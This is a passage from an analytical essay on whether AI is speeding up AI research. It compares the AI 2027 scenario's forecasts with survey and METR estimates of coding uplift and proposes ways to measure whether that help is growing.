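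Kokotajlo's assumption about uplift suggests how far this strengthening could go. If uplift minus one doubles every five months while the index rises 15 points a year, each doubling takes 6.25 points. The gain in uplift per point is then about 5.5% at an uplift of 2x and approaches 11% as uplift becomes very large, so it never reaches the 15% threshold. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would just reach the threshold, but only at an uplift of around 40x. Both figures are for coding, and the gain for research as a whole would be smaller. If the returns to research are near 1, a self-sustaining acceleration would therefore need AI to help with much more than code.

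### The paths the models assumed

Most of the evidence shows that AI speeds up AI research, at least with models released since late 2025. It is harder to tell whether the speedup has grown as the forecasters assumed.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. The December 2025 formulas give a speedup of only 1.13x to 1.27x for a coding uplift of 2x to 4x. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project similarly estimated that overall AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and that uplift was well behind the other measures. This was partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario begins.

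A lower starting value also makes later growth look faster. Suppose coding uplift was 2x in August 2026. If it was 1.3x when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, uplift minus one has doubled about every nine months. If it was 1.1x, the doubling time is a little under five months, close to Kokotajlo's estimate. If developers were slower with AI, as in METR's first trial, uplift minus one was negative and has no doubling time. A forecast that extrapolates uplift therefore depends on how useful AI was in early 2025, which nobody measured with a controlled trial inside an AI company.

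Kwa's path is easier to compare with Greenblatt's estimate, because both are for research labour. At the midpoints of Kwa's inputs, AI can do about half of research tasks by August 2026, which doubles the labour for each remaining task. Greenblatt's 1.7x corresponds to AI doing about 41% of research tasks. His estimate is therefore somewhat below Kwa's path, but much closer to it than to a speedup that stopped growing in 2025.

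Until the autumn, the evidence suggested that the speedup was growing more slowly than AI 2027 had assumed. METR's investigation of Anthropic instead puts the overall speedup at 1.7x, which is ahead of the scenario. In about three months, the AI Futures Project went from judging uplift to be well behind schedule to judging it ahead. AI's help is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, and most of the shift probably comes from replacing estimates of how much staff gain from AI with an estimate of how fast the company is progressing. METR's estimate is better in principle because it needs no assumptions about dilution. But it covers one company over a short period, and METR could only guess how much of the change in the company's pace AI had caused.

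### How to tell growing help from constant help

Another trial comparing work with and without AI would probably fail as the last one did, because fewer and fewer developers will agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to one condition for all their work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that measures the benefit of using a more capable model. For example, a company could give some teams its newest model and others last year's. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the trial would measure how much AI's help had grown in a year.

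The most useful outcome measure would be the pace of progress at fixed compute. If a company trains larger models while AI starts helping its researchers, its capabilities will rise faster for both reasons. A capability index would combine the two effects, but measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can separate them. Training a model to GPT-2's level took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, an average improvement of about 2.5x a year. If AI's help is growing, that yearly factor should increase by more than growth in staff and experiments would explain. Small models are an imperfect guide because algorithms seem to have improved faster at the largest scales, and AI companies no longer publish how much compute their best models use.

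The easiest test is to repeat the same survey with the same people and track uplift minus one. If respondents always exaggerate this gain by the same proportion, its doubling time will still be right. Existing surveys give very different values.

| Survey | Uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, over seven months | 1.25x to 4x | 2 months |
| METR's respondents, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 7 months |
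| METR's respondents, forecast to March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | 21 months |

The Anthropic figure is partly due to Mythos Preview arriving ahead of the company's usual trend, and METR's respondents were recalling 2025. METR wants to survey the same people again. If AI's help stays constant, they should still report about 2x in March 2027. They forecast 2.5x, and a doubling time of five months would give about 6.3x.
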